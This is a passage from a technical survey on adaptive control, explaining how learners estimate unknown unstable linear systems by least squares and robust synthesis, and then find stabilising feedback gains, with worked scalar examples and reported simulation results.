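Two unstable modes with nearly equal growth are hard to tell apart. If two separate states grow by factors of 1.10 and 1.11, their records are almost proportional over the last steps, which dominate V. Ignoring later noise, only about 0.2% of the second state's sum of squares is independent of the first. The learner needs about 30 extra steps to make up for this, during which the state grows another 22-fold.

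If the factors are exactly equal, no record is long enough. Faradonbeh and colleagues call a matrix regular if each of its unstable eigenvalues has only one independent eigenvector. Sarkar and Rakhlin compare two matrices with the same eigenvalue:

- rows (1.1, 1) and (0, 1.1), which is regular
- rows (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.1), which is irregular, because every vector is an eigenvector.

In the irregular system both states grow at the same rate, so their ratio settles and the state moves out along a straight line determined by the first few disturbances. The record gives a precise estimate of growth along this line, but growth across it shows only in small deviations. Because the line is the one the state eventually follows, later disturbances must cancel the deviation at any given step. The deviations are therefore correlated with the noise that follows them, which biases the estimate of growth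 across the line however long the record is. In exact arithmetic, the estimated growth factor across the line tends to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 instead of 1.1, so an unstable direction appears stable.

Sarkar and Rakhlin proved that least squares is inconsistent for the irregular matrix, so its error does not vanish however long the record. They also simulated both systems for 1,000 steps. For the regular matrix, the estimate of the upper right entry was close to the true value of 1. For the irregular matrix, the estimates clustered around −0.55 and 0.55, although the true value was 0. Rounding probably explains the size of these errors. By step 1,000 the state exceeds 10^41, and a computer that stores 16 digits loses the deviations from the line altogether. An estimate that contains only the growth along the line has an upper right entry between −0.55 and 0.55, most often near the two extremes.

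*Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set* (2026) cites this result as inconsistency "for unstable systems", which is too broad, since least squares works for regular unstable systems. It also cites earlier work by Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli, who showed that a learner can identify even an unstable system if it only has to choose from a finite list of models that includes the true one.

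A matrix with randomly drawn entries is regular with probability one. But engineers build irregular systems when they install identical unstable machines side by side. Each machine then needs its own actuator, because a single input cannot stabilise two independent modes with the same eigenvalue. A system that one input can stabilise is therefore always regular. With several inputs, a randomly chosen gain makes the closed loop regular, and the theorem of Faradonbeh and colleagues then applies to it.

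### Noise with heavy tails

The ellipsoid above assumes that very large disturbances are about as rare as under a normal distribution. A single large shock matters more than usual in an unstable system. If the state grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, a shock 100 times the normal size has the same effect as about 25 steps of growth. Faradonbeh and colleagues allow heavier tails in their analysis of unstable systems, provided that the probability of a large disturbance still falls exponentially in some power of its size. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives confidence ellipsoids for regression under weaker assumptions about the noise.

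Yang and Shin (2026), in *Learning Linear Systems under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, go further and assume only that the average of |w|^p is finite for some p above 2. Their bound on the least-squares error, which covers only stable systems, shrinks as T^(−1/2 + 1/p). With p = 4, the bound is about 0.1 after 10,000 steps, compared with 0.01 for normal noise, ignoring constants. Their simulations did not show the slower rate, so the bound may be too pessimistic.

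Least squares also does not use the shape of the noise distribution. Hu and Li (2026), in *Joint Identification of Linear Dynamics and Noise Covariance via Distributional Estimation*, found in simulations that maximum likelihood and one other estimator were more accurate. Both estimators require the learner to know the family of the distribution, for example Student's t.

### The batch reactor experiments

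These theorems bound the error in Θ, but when the state could blow up, we also need to know how likely the learner's controller is to fail. *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization* (Hafshejani and Faradonbeh, 2026) measures this in simulation. Its main test system is a continuous-time linear model of a chemical batch reactor with four states and two inputs. A mode of such a system grows if its eigenvalue has a positive real part. The eigenvalues here are 1.99, 0.06, −5.06 and −8.67, so two modes are unstable, and the state reaches about 10^10 within roughly ten seconds.

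The learner starts with no stabilising gain. It applies random inputs drawn from a normal distribution, holding each one constant for a short interval, and then estimates A and B by a continuous-time version of least squares. It computes its gain by certainty equivalence. A run counts as a failure if that gain does not stabilise the true system. Hafshejani and Faradonbeh varied the number of separate runs N from 1 to 10 and their length T from 1 to 10 seconds, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. Their results fit the relation

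log P(failure) = −c · N T g log(1 + σ_u²) / ( σ_w² (n + d) ).

Here σ_u² is the variance of the inputs and σ_w² is the variance of the noise. The number g measures how strongly the inputs can move the state within one second in the direction they affect least. The constant c depends on the system and on how long the learner holds each input.

The failure probability thus falls exponentially with the total observation time NT. For a system made of two copies of the reactor, the fitted constant is c = 170.1. With g = 0.28, σ_w² = 16 and σ_u² = 2, the formula gives a failure probability of about 6.6% after ten seconds of total observation and 0.4% after twenty.

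Ten runs of one second are about as informative as one run of ten seconds, but they keep the state much smaller. The fastest mode grows by a factor of about 7 in one second and by a factor of more than 400 million in ten. Short runs are therefore preferable if the learner can reset the system, which it cannot do on a single trajectory.

To test the effect of dimension, Hafshejani and Faradonbeh combined up to seven copies of the reactor and had the learner estimate the full matrices. Identical copies form an irregular system, but the failure probability followed the relation. The experiment used ten two-second runs. Each run grows in a different direction, which probably supplied the information that one long run would lack.

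### Stronger inputs help less and less

The input variance σ_u² appears in the relation only inside a logarithm, which Hafshejani and Faradonbeh call signal saturation. For the two-copy reactor, raising σ_u² from 2 to 50 lowers the failure probability as much as observing the system for 3.6 times as long. If the effect were proportional to the variance, it would match observing for 25 times as long. Larger inputs also push the state further from zero, so shortening the record this way has a substantial drawback.

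They attribute saturation to correlation between states and inputs. During each interval, the state already contains the response to the current input, so stronger inputs make the two more correlated and make it harder to estimate A and B separately. They saw no saturation in their earlier work, where only A was unknown.

The random choice of inputs may be another cause, because it produces the same logarithm in a much simpler problem. Suppose a learner knows a in the scalar system and estimates b from m normally distributed inputs, with noise of variance 1. For given inputs, the probability that the error exceeds r is at most 2 exp(−r² Σu²/2). Averaging over the inputs turns this into

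2 (1 + r²σ_u²)^(−m/2).

The logarithm of the bound falls in proportion to the number of steps m but only slowly with σ_u². When the inputs are strong, most of the remaining failures are runs in which all the inputs happened to be small. If every input were exactly σ_u or −σ_u, the bound would be 2 exp(−r²mσ_u²/2) and would not saturate. Hafshejani and Faradonbeh used only normally distributed inputs, so their experiments cannot show how much of the saturation is due to that choice.

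### Which errors matter

In another experiment they made one of the stable modes, with eigenvalue −5.06, very hard to estimate. They removed the noise that drives it and weakened its response to the inputs until the controllability measure g fell from about 0.05 to 10^−8. The error in the estimated matrices rose sharply, but the failure probability stayed the same, because that mode decays on its own and a poor estimate of it hardly affects the closed loop. Weakening the inputs' effect on the slower unstable mode did raise the failure probability, as the relation predicts.

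The total error in Θ is therefore a poor guide to whether a controller will work. A large error can do little harm, as with the stable mode, but in a three-state example by Faradonbeh and colleagues, an error of only 3% in a single entry destabilised the system.

The learner also needs the correct number of states for the system. In Hafshejani and Faradonbeh's tests on an unstable three-state oscillator, leaving out one state or adding a redundant fourth made failures much more common.

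The relation is an empirical fit, and Hafshejani and Faradonbeh leave its proof for future work. They report similar results for other unstable systems. A learner could not use the formula to decide when to stop, because c and g depend on the unknown A and B. The experiments used 10,000 repetitions, so they cannot show whether the failure probability keeps falling exponentially much below 1 in 10,000.

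## From an uncertain estimate to a stabilising controller

A learner that has estimated A and B must still use its estimates to choose a gain that stabilises the true system. Certainty equivalence is the simplest way to choose it. When the objective does not penalise inputs, the certainty-equivalent gain in the scalar example is K = −â/b̂, where â and b̂ are the estimates of a and b. The true system has a = 1.2 and b = 1, so its closed-loop factor is 1.2 − â/b̂, and the gain stabilises it exactly when â/b̂ lies between 0.2 and 2.2.

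Suppose â = 1.2 is exactly right. If b̂ = 0.6, the ratio is 2 and the factor is −0.8, so the system is stable. If b̂ = 0.5, the ratio is 2.4 and the factor is −1.2, so the state changes sign and grows by a fifth at every step. A b̂ with the wrong sign fails whatever its size. Overestimates are safer because they weaken the gain, and b̂ can be almost six times too large before the gain fails. Penalising inputs also weakens the gain. With Q = R = 1, the Riccati gain still stabilises the true system at b̂ = 0.2.

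### The stabilising neighbourhood

When â is plotted against b̂, the positive estimates for which the gain −â/b̂ stabilises the true system fill a wedge between the lines â = 0.2b̂ and â = 2.2b̂. The true pair (1.2, 1) lies 0.41 from the nearer line, so every estimate within 0.41 of the truth gives a stabilising gain. Larger systems also have such a region, called the stabilising neighbourhood. It is a ball around the true A and B in which every model yields a certainty-equivalent gain that stabilises the true system.

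Its size depends on how much margin the optimal controller has. Lale and colleagues call a system (κ, γ)-stabilisable if its optimal gain K has norm at most κ and

A + BK = HLH⁻¹, with ‖L‖ ≤ 1 − γ and ‖H‖‖H⁻¹‖ ≤ κ.

H is a change of coordinates. The conditions on H and L imply the earlier bound of κ(1 − γ)^t on growth over t steps. Every stabilisable system satisfies the definition for some κ ≥ 1 and some γ between 0 and 1.

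If Q and R have norms below ᾱ, the solution of the Riccati equation has norm at most D = ᾱκ²(1 + κ²)/γ. Lale and colleagues then prove that the gain computed from an estimate stabilises the true system if the estimation error is at most the smaller of

√(σ²nD / (142D⁸)) and 1/(54D⁵),

where σ² is the variance of each noise component. The closed loop keeps a definite margin, with κ√2 in place of κ and γ/2 in place of γ.

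The proof uses the quadratic cost law of Simchowitz and Foster, which here limits the loss to 142D⁸ times the square of the error. The first limit keeps this loss below σ²nD, which is also an upper bound on the optimal cost. The average cost under the computed gain is therefore at most 2σ²nD. A gain with a finite average cost must be stabilising, and the size of the cost limits how slowly deviations can die out.

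For κ = 2, γ = 0.5 and ᾱ = 1, D is 40 and the second limit is about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The first limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for one state and noise of variance 1, so the second is stricter. A learner whose error shrank as 1/√T would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ steps to reach it, or nearly a billion years at a thousand steps a second.

These constants give a sufficient condition, so an estimate outside the ball may also work. In the scalar example with Q = R = 1, κ is 1 and γ is 0.59, which makes D about 3.4 and the guaranteed radius about 0.00004. The true radius is about 0.65. The gap arises because the proof has to cover the worst system with a given κ and γ, and because the guaranteed radius scales with the inverse fifth power of D. If D is twice the norm of the actual Riccati solution, the radius is 32 times smaller. The lemma is useful for theory because the radius shrinks only as a power of κ and 1/γ,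 so the number of steps required to estimate the system that accurately need not be exponential in them.

### Designing against the error bound

A learner never knows its actual error, but it can often bound it, and can then look for a gain that stabilises every model within the bound. Take the estimates â = 1.1 and b̂ = 0.9, and suppose each may be wrong by up to ε. The largest closed-loop factor among the models in this range is

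|1.1 + 0.9K| + ε(1 + |K|).

The table compares the certainty-equivalent gain for Q = R = 1 with the gain that minimises this worst case.

| Error bound ε | Worst factor, K = −0.74 | Worst factor, K = −1.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.11 |

At ε = 0.4, the certainty-equivalent gain fails if the true parameters are a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, but any gain between −1.31 and −1 stabilises every system in the range. When ε is 0.45 or more, no single gain stabilises them all, so the learner needs more data.

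Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, extended this kind of robust synthesis to learned systems with many states. Their method takes the estimated matrices and separate bounds, ε_A and ε_B, on the errors in A and B. Under a gain K, the model error acts as an extra disturbance (Δ_A + Δ_B K)x, where Δ_A and Δ_B are the unknown errors. Let g be the largest factor by which the estimated closed loop amplifies a sustained disturbance of any frequency. With one state, g = 1/(1 − |â + b̂K|). If

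(ε_A + ε_B‖K‖) g < 1,

the disturbance caused by the model error cannot sustain itself, and the gain stabilises every model within the bounds.

With one state, this condition is the same as requiring the worst factor in the table to be below 1. With several states, it is sufficient but not necessary, because the argument does not use the fact that the errors are the same fixed matrices at every step. A robust design can therefore fail to find a gain even when some gain would stabilise every model in the range.

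Among the controllers that pass a test of this kind, the method chooses one that minimises an upper bound on the true cost. If none passes, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. The paper proves that a solution exists whenever the product on the left, computed for the true system and its optimal gain, is at most 1/5. The relative increase in cost over the optimum is then at most five times that product. In the scalar example, the guarantee covers errors of up to about 0.066 in both coefficients, well over a thousand times the radius from the neighbourhood lemma.

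The method depends on good error bounds. Dean and colleagues prove bounds for independent runs that each start from zero, but the constants are again large. For three states, three inputs and equal noise and input variances, guaranteeing an error in B below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million runs. In their experiments they use the bootstrap instead. They simulate the estimated model many times, re-estimate A and B from each simulated data set, and use the 95th percentile of the resulting errors as the bound. These bounds were roughly twice the actual errors, but the bootstrap has no comparable guarantee for a small sample.

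The test system is the cooling model described by Recht, with a separate input for each heat source and a cost that weights deviations a thousand times less than inputs. After 60 runs of six steps each, the certainty-equivalent gain stabilised the true system in only about 80 of 100 repetitions. The cost weights help explain the failures because they favour gains that barely stabilise the system. If an estimate puts the fastest mode's growth factor at 0.99 instead of 1.024, the Riccati equation gives that mode a gain of about −0.023, and the true mode still grows by 0.1% a step. The calculation gives no warning of this, whereas the robust design problem becomes infeasible when the errors are too large.

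### A semidefinite programme for stable gains

Searching for a gain directly is awkward, because the cost is not a convex function of K and a solver can get stuck. Cohen, Hassidim and colleagues (2018), in *Online Linear Quadratic Control*, search instead over the covariance matrix Σ that the state and input would have in the long run. Its blocks are Σxx for the state, Σuu for the input, and Σux for the covariance between them. The problem becomes

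minimise trace(QΣxx) + trace(RΣuu)
subject to Σxx = [A B] Σ [A B]ᵀ + W, Σ ⪰ 0, trace(Σ) ≤ ν.

W is the noise covariance, and Σ ⪰ 0 means that no combination of states and inputs has a negative variance. This is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem that computers solve efficiently. The gain is K = ΣuxΣxx⁻¹.

The first constraint requires the covariance to stay the same from one step to the next. In the scalar example with K = −0.3 and noise of variance 1, the state's variance s must satisfy s = 0.81s + 1, which gives 5.26. With no control, the equation is s = 1.44s + 1, and its only solution is −2.27, which cannot be a variance. Similarly, for matrices, if v is a left eigenvector of A + BK with eigenvalue λ, the constraint implies that the variance along v exceeds |λ|² times itself, so |λ| must be below 1.

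Every feasible Σ therefore gives a stabilising gain, as long as noise enters in every direction. In many earlier formulations only the exact optimum gave one, which is inconvenient when a solver stops slightly short of it. The ceiling ν also controls the stability margin. If the noise variance is at least σ² in every direction, the closed loop satisfies the bounds above with κ = √ν/σ and γ = 1/(2κ²). For K = −0.3, the total variance of state and input is 5.74, which gives γ = 0.087, compared with the true value of 0.1.

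The programme takes A, B, W and ν as given, and it is infeasible when no controller can keep the total variance within ν. Cohen and colleagues designed it for known systems whose costs change over time. Chen and Hazan run it on estimated matrices and drop the objective because they need only a feasible point. A feasible solution certifies stability only for the estimated model. To extend the guarantee to the true system, Chen and Hazan require each estimated matrix to be accurate to within γ²/(10⁵n²κ⁸). With one state, κ = 2 and γ = 1/8, this is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is as impractical as the neighbourhood lemma.

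The 2019 algorithm of Cohen and colleagues accounts for estimation error in the constraint by subtracting a multiple of trace(ΣV⁻¹) from the right-hand side in every direction. This term is large when Σ is large in directions that the data barely cover, so uncertainty loosens the constraint. The resulting controller is optimistic and might work only if the true system is favourable, so the algorithm needs a warm-up under a given stabilising gain.

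### Certifying a gain from a single trajectory

To find a first stabilising controller, uncertainty has to tighten the constraint. Treven, Curi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory*, require one covariance Σ to satisfy

Σxx ⪰ [A B] Σ [A B]ᵀ + σ²I

for every model (A, B) in an ellipsoid around the estimate. This amounts to infinitely many constraints, but a result called the S-lemma turns them into a single matrix inequality that a solver can handle. Any solution gives a gain that stabilises every model in the ellipsoid.

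Treven and colleagues also extended the robust synthesis of Dean and colleagues from separate error bounds to the same ellipsoid. This synthesis limits the amplification of disturbances, while the other method searches for a covariance. They proved that rescaling the variables turns a solution of either into a solution of the other, so both methods succeed or fail on exactly the same ellipsoids. Unlike the robust synthesis, the covariance method also minimises an upper bound on the worst cost in the ellipsoid.

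Their algorithm, called Exploration, uses feasibility as a stopping rule:

1. Apply a random input and record the next state.
2. Update the estimate and the ellipsoid.
3. Try to solve the semidefinite programme. If it has a solution, return the gain and stop; otherwise go back to the first step.

The four-step record used earlier to illustrate least squares, which gave estimates of 1.13 and 1.07, shows how the rule works. This example uses a 90% ellipsoid and a prior wide enough to ignore. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, the gain −1 keeps the closed-loop factor within 0.63 for every model in the ellipsoid, so the learner can stop. If the standard deviation is 1, even the best gain, −1.06, allows factors up to 1.19, so the learner has to continue.

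The ellipsoid is Bayesian. Before seeing any data, the learner treats every entry of A and B as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/λ, where the learner chooses λ. Given the data, the ellipsoid then contains the true A and B with probability 1 − δ. The confidence ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues needs no prior, but its margin can stop shrinking when the system is unstable. Treven and colleagues knew of no prior-free ellipsoid that was valid at every step and shrank to zero in unstable systems.

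The prior weakens the guarantee, because a failure probability of 10% is an average over systems drawn from the prior, and the method can fail much more often on a particular system. In one test, with a = 1.5, b = 1.8 and noise of variance 1, the programme became feasible after four steps both for λ = 1/4 and for λ = 3. With λ = 3 the prior has a standard deviation of only 0.58, so the true b lies more than three standard deviations from zero. The ellipsoid for λ = 3 missed the true system, so the certificate did not apply to it. If the learner knows an upper limit C on the overall size of A and B, Treven and colleagues suggest λ ≈ 1/C² and support this rule with simulations.

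With random inputs, the algorithm stops with high probability after a number of steps proportional to (1 + ‖K‖)²g², up to logarithmic factors, where K is any stabilising gain and g is the amplification it produces on the true system. The bound is therefore largest for systems that need large gains or remain sensitive to disturbances under control. It limits only the number of steps, and the control cost during those steps can be exponential in the system's parameters, as Treven and colleagues point out.

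To limit the growth, they also tried adding feedback to the random inputs before any gain had a certificate. One rule uses the current certainty-equivalent gain. Another, min-max, picks the gain with the smallest worst-case closed-loop norm over the ellipsoid. The third shrinks the ellipsoid until the programme becomes feasible and uses the resulting gain. With these rules, the algorithm is no longer proven to stop, but any certificate it finds is still valid. The table gives the median number of steps on the cooling model with Q = R = I, with the median natural logarithm of the cost in brackets.

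| Inputs while exploring | Robust gain, ellipsoid | Robust gain, ball | Certainty-equivalent gain, ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 44 (8.7) | 84 (11) | 50 (9.3) |
| Certainty-equivalent feedback | 25 (6.2) | 110 (7.4) | 53 (6.8) |
| Min-max feedback | 24 (7.1) | 120 (7.9) | 58 (7.8) |
| Shrunken-ellipsoid feedback | 26 (7.2) | 170 (9.1) | 78 (8.6) |

The ball represents the error bounds of Dean and colleagues, which ignore that the data determine some directions much better than others. With random inputs, replacing the ball with the ellipsoid cuts the number of steps by almost half and the cost by a factor of about ten. The difference in steps is larger with feedback, probably because feedback makes the inputs depend on the states, which stretches the ellipsoid.

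In the last column, the learner stopped once the certainty-equivalent gain stabilised 1,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid's surface. This test is lenient because it can miss a model on which the gain fails, yet the robust gain still qualified sooner. However, the cooling model's fastest mode grows less than threefold in 44 steps, so we can infer little from these costs about systems whose states grow quickly.

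### What caution costs

When the estimate is already good, a robust gain usually has a higher cost. On the true scalar system, the cautious gain −1.22 from the first table has a cost of 2.49 per step, compared with 1.96 for the certainty-equivalent gain and 1.95 for the optimum. Dean and colleagues also found that the certainty-equivalent controller often outperformed the robust ones whenever it stabilised the system. Much of the loss came from minimising the upper bound on cost. When they instead minimised the cost on the estimated model and required only stability for all models within the bounds, performance improved by nearly an order of magnitude. They had no sample-complexity guarantee for this variant, but it seems the better default.

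The regret from certainty equivalence can be concentrated in a few runs. On the cooling model, Lale and colleagues simulated a learner that kept updating its certainty-equivalent gain and added perturbations of constant variance. Its average regret over 200 runs of 200 steps was 3.7 × 10¹⁰. The average for the best 90% of runs was 21,000, so blow-ups in the worst 10% accounted for almost all of the total. On a model of a Boeing 747, the two averages were nearly equal, at 48,000 and 45,000. A designer who tested only a few runs of the cooling model could easily miss the danger.

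A user who wants a certificate needs more data. Certainty equivalence can supply a gain as soon as least squares has a solution, and that gain may well work. A robust design is possible only once the ellipsoid is small enough for one gain to stabilise every system in it. In the scalar example, no single gain stabilises both the models (1.2, 1) and (1.2, −1), so the programme returns nothing until the data rule one of them out. Until then, the learner still has to choose an input at every step while the state grows.

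## Methods that explore first and control afterwards

The simplest way to choose those inputs is to ignore the control cost until some gain stabilises the system. The oldest methods of this kind try one gain after another, without estimating A and B, and stop changing the gain once the state decays.

### Searching for a gain that holds

This work began with the problem of stabilising the continuous-time system dx/dt = ax + bu when a and b are unknown and b is nonzero but may have either sign. A large enough feedback gain stabilises the system if its sign is opposite to that of b. Morse conjectured in 1983 that no smooth controller with one adjustable number could work for either sign of b. Nussbaum (1983), in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control*, proved the conjecture for polynomial and rational rules, but also found a smooth rule that works for either sign.

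Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, give a simple rule of this type:

u = z² cos(z) · x, with dz/dt = x².

The number z is the running total of the squared state, so it grows whenever the state is nonzero. As z grows, the gain z² cos z swings between ever larger positive and negative values. Eventually the gain has the right sign and is large enough to shrink the state, and z levels off.

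A short calculation shows why this cannot fail. The rate of change of x² is 2(a + bz² cos z)x², and x² is itself the rate of change of z. Integrating from z = 0 gives

x² = x(0)² + 2az + 2b(z² sin z + 2z cos z − 2 sin z).

For large z, the term z² sin z dominates and swings between huge positive and negative values, so the right-hand side reaches zero at some finite z whatever the sign of b. Since x² cannot be negative, z never passes that value, and the state tends to zero. For a = 1 and x(0) = 1, z stops at about 2.8 and the state peaks at 2.3 if b = 1, while z stops at about 6.1 and the state peaks at 7.1 if b = −1. Other swinging functions also work. *Multiparameter, polynomial adaptive tracking for minimum phase systems* (Nikitin, Ilchmann and Prätzel-Wolters, 1992) defines a Nussbaum function as one whose running average takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values.

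*Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Mårtensson, 1985) extended the search to any number of states and inputs. The controller moves its gain along a fixed path that comes arbitrarily close to every gain matrix. A running total s of the squared states and inputs determines the position h on the path, for example h = √(log s). If the controller observes the whole state, the designer only has to know that some fixed gain stabilises the system.

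The proof uses two facts. First, a small change to a stabilising gain leaves it stabilising, so the path repeatedly crosses a region of such gains, each time over a length of at least δ. Second, the position moves more slowly as s grows. Eventually, the total cost of bringing the state to zero moves h by less than δ/2, and the controller stays in the region permanently.

This argument guarantees convergence in the limit but doesn't bound the convergence time or the size of the state. The search ends by slowing down, which requires a large s, and s becomes large only through large states and inputs. With h = √(log s), the search reaches h = 5 only when s is about 70 billion. When Fu and Barmish simulated a controller of this type on the scalar system with a = 1 and b = −1, the state started at 1 and peaked at 300,000. Mårtensson called the controller "absolutely useless for every practical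 purpose" and valued it only as a proof that adaptive control is possible with so little prior knowledge. Brogliato (1992) describes the early behaviour of schemes based on Nussbaum's gain as "quite violent".

These proofs also assume there is no noise. Under persistent noise the running total never stops growing, so the gain keeps moving and eventually leaves the stabilising region. Fu and Barmish showed this in a simulation of the rule above with a measurement error of only 0.25 sin 100t. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters (1987) found that arbitrarily small sinusoidal disturbances to the input cause bursts, in which a state that had settled suddenly grows again. The bursts disappeared when z added up x instead of x², since positive and negative values then cancel, and even a disturbance of 1000 cos 10t had little effect. However, their theorem requires the accumulated disturbance to stay bounded,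 so it does not cover independent random disturbances, whose sum is unbounded.

Fu and Barmish avoid the long search by making the stronger assumption that the designer knows a limit on the number of states and a closed, bounded set that contains the system. A finite list of gains is then enough, because each gain also stabilises the systems close to the one it was designed for. The controller applies the gains in turn and moves on whenever a measure of the state's size fails to shrink at the expected rate. Without noise, it passes through the list at most once, and the state then decays exponentially. In the discrete-time example with a = 1.2 and b equal to 1 or −1, the list needs only the gains −1.2 and 1.2. The wrong gain multiplies the state by 2.4 at every step until the controller drops it. The guaranteed limit on the state's size is a product with one factor for each gain, so it can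 be enormous for a long list.

### Random linear feedback

A search of this kind learns nothing about the gains it has not tried. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), in *Finite Time Adaptive Stabilization of LQ Systems*, instead use a few trial gains to estimate the whole system. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw m = 1 + d/n gains, rounding d/n up, with independent standard normal entries. Call them L₁, …, L_m.
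2. Apply each gain for a fixed number of steps, and estimate its closed-loop matrix A + BLᵢ by least squares.
3. Collect all models (A, B) that agree with every one of these estimates to within a set tolerance.
4. Take any model in this set and compute its gain from the Riccati equation.

A and B together contain n(n + d) unknowns, and the closed loop under each gain supplies n² numbers. Two gains are therefore enough unless there are more inputs than states.

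Switching between random gains separates A from B, as in the earlier scalar example. With two random gains this works with probability one if there are no more inputs than states, because L₁ − L₂ then has full rank. The step is unreliable when the gains are close together. In the scalar example, if the learner estimates the closed-loop factors for the gains 0.10 and 0.12 with an error of up to 0.01 each, its estimate of b can be wrong by as much as 1. The algorithm therefore sets its tolerance according to how different the gains are, and the learner may redraw them if they are too similar.

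Choosing L at random also avoids irregularity, the property that makes least squares fail on identical unstable machines. For example, if two machines have states that each grow by a factor of 1.1 a step, and each machine has its own actuator, then A is 1.1 times the identity and B is the identity. The closed loop is irregular only if L is a multiple of the identity. Its off-diagonal entries would have to be zero and its diagonal entries equal, which has probability zero when the entries are independent normal draws. The proof covers every stabilisable system. The closed loop also almost surely has no eigenvalue of absolute value exactly 1, as the estimation theorem requires.

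The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model left in the set yields a stabilising gain. The system only has to be stabilisable, and the learner needs no bounds on the entries of A and B. The noise must be independent from step to step and reach every direction of the state, but it can have fairly heavy tails.

But the required length of each trial depends on the radius of the stabilising neighbourhood and on properties of the closed loops, none of which the learner knows. In practice someone has to guess the length, and the guarantee does not cover a wrong guess. Lale and colleagues also object that the paper does not analyse the control cost, and that the state presumably grows exponentially while the learner is using the random gains.

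In the scalar example, a standard normal gain stabilises the system with probability 41%. With probability 21%, it multiplies the state by more than 2 a step, or more than 1,000-fold in ten steps. Random gains do worse on larger systems. With 100 states, each with its own input of unit strength, the random gain matrix alone has a spectral radius of about 10. Unless A cancels much of this matrix, the state grows roughly tenfold a step, far faster than it would in most plants without control.

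In *Randomized Algorithms for Data-Driven Stabilization of Stochastic Linear Systems*, Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2019) compared random feedback with a variant that draws random models A and B, computes the Riccati gain for each, and applies it to the true system. Their test system had three states and three inputs, and they ran each setting 100 times with two to five gains.

Both methods eventually stabilised the system even with two gains, but they were much slower and less accurate than with three, four or five, which all performed about equally well. With three states and three inputs, two gains supply exactly as many equations as there are unknowns. A third gain probably helps by protecting against an unlucky pair. The variance of the random draws hardly mattered within a wide range, but when the draws were very small, noise hid the differences between the gains, and when they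 were very large, the state diverged immediately.

The test was mild because the system's two unstable modes grow by only about 7% a step, so a learner could collect a long record before the state grew very large. The paper reports the accuracy of the estimates and how often stabilisation succeeded, but not how large the state became.

### Pulses that drown out the noise

Chen and Hazan wanted guarantees that hold when an adversary chooses the disturbances. Such disturbances can make least squares inconsistent, and the scalar example shows how they can mislead any method. Suppose the adversary can add a disturbance of magnitude up to 1 at each step. While the state x is below 3.3, the adversary can add −0.3x, and the system with a = 1.2 then produces the same record as an undisturbed system with a = 0.9. No estimator can distinguish the two until the state becomes larger. At a state of 100,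 the adversary can change the apparent value of a by only 0.01.

Their algorithm therefore makes the state large on purpose. Suppose the scalar state starts at 1, the learner applies one pulse of 100 and then no input, and the disturbances are 1 and −1. The next two states are

1.2 × 1 + 100 + 1 = 102.2 and 1.2 × 102.2 − 1 = 121.64.

Dividing the first state by the pulse gives b ≈ 1.02, and dividing the second state by the first gives a ≈ 1.19. With a pulse of 1, the states would be 3.2 and 2.84, which would give b = 3.2 and a ≈ 0.89.

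Suppose the system has a second input with the same effect, which the learner tests next. The state of 121.64 would grow to about 146 without any input. If the second pulse were also 100, the state would reach 246, and the second input would seem to have an effect of 2.46 instead of 1. To keep the error at 2%, the second pulse has to be about 7,300. A third input would need a pulse of about 536,000, and a tenth about 6 × 10¹⁸. With one state, the learner could avoid such large pulses by using its estimate of a to predict the growth and subtracting it. With many states, it may not be able to work out A until it has tested every input.

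In general, the learner sends one pulse through each input, with q zero inputs after it, where q is the controllability index. After a pulse of size ξ through input i, the next states are approximately ξ times column i of B, then of AB, and so on up to A^q B. Once the learner has tested all inputs, it solves

A [B AB … A^(q−1)B] = [AB A²B … A^q B]

for A. The solution is unique because q steps are enough for the inputs to reach every direction of the state. The learner then finds a gain with the semidefinite programme described earlier and applies it until the state has shrunk to a moderate size.

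Exploration takes d(q + 1) steps, which is remarkably few. With 100 states, 20 inputs and q = 5, it takes 120, the same as the minimum of n + d for a system without noise. The size of the pulses is another matter. The algorithm takes q, an upper limit β on the norms of A and B, and a measure of controllability as given, and from these it sets the pulse at step t through input i to

ξᵢ = (8β)^(t−1) / ε₀^i,

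where ε₀ is small enough to guarantee the accuracy that the semidefinite programme needs. It shrinks at least as fast as (8β)^(−3q), so even a system with one input, and hence one pulse, needs an exponentially large one if q is large.

For the scalar example with β = 1.2, the formula gives a pulse of about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. The algorithm then applies the new gain for about 630,000 steps because the guaranteed decay is so slow. A closed-loop factor of 0.41 would bring the state back to 1 in about 42 steps. Lale and colleagues put the inputs for the three-state cooling model at about 10²⁸ and left the method out of their experiments because they considered it impractical.

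These sizes are so large because the proof is conservative. In the scalar example, a pulse of 10 would be enough. For any disturbances of at most 1, the estimates then give a gain −â/b̂ between −1.27 and −0.92, and all such gains stabilise the system. But the learner couldn't know this beforehand, because b is unknown. If b were 0.01, a pulse of 10 would move the state by only 0.1, and the disturbances would hide the change.

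### The regret bound

Under adversarial disturbances no controller is best in advance, so Chen and Hazan compare the learner with the best member of a class of linear controllers chosen in hindsight. The costs may also change from step to step. With high probability, regret is at most

2^(O(𝓛 log 𝓛)) + Õ(poly · T^(2/3)),

where 𝓛 = qd + n + G + β + κ. Here κ measures how hard the system is to control, and G limits how steeply the costs rise. Õ hides logarithmic factors. For strongly convex costs, which include the quadratic costs of LQR when Q and R are positive definite, T^(2/3) improves to √T. The exponential term is the start-up cost, and their lower bound shows that some exponential start-up cost is unavoidable.

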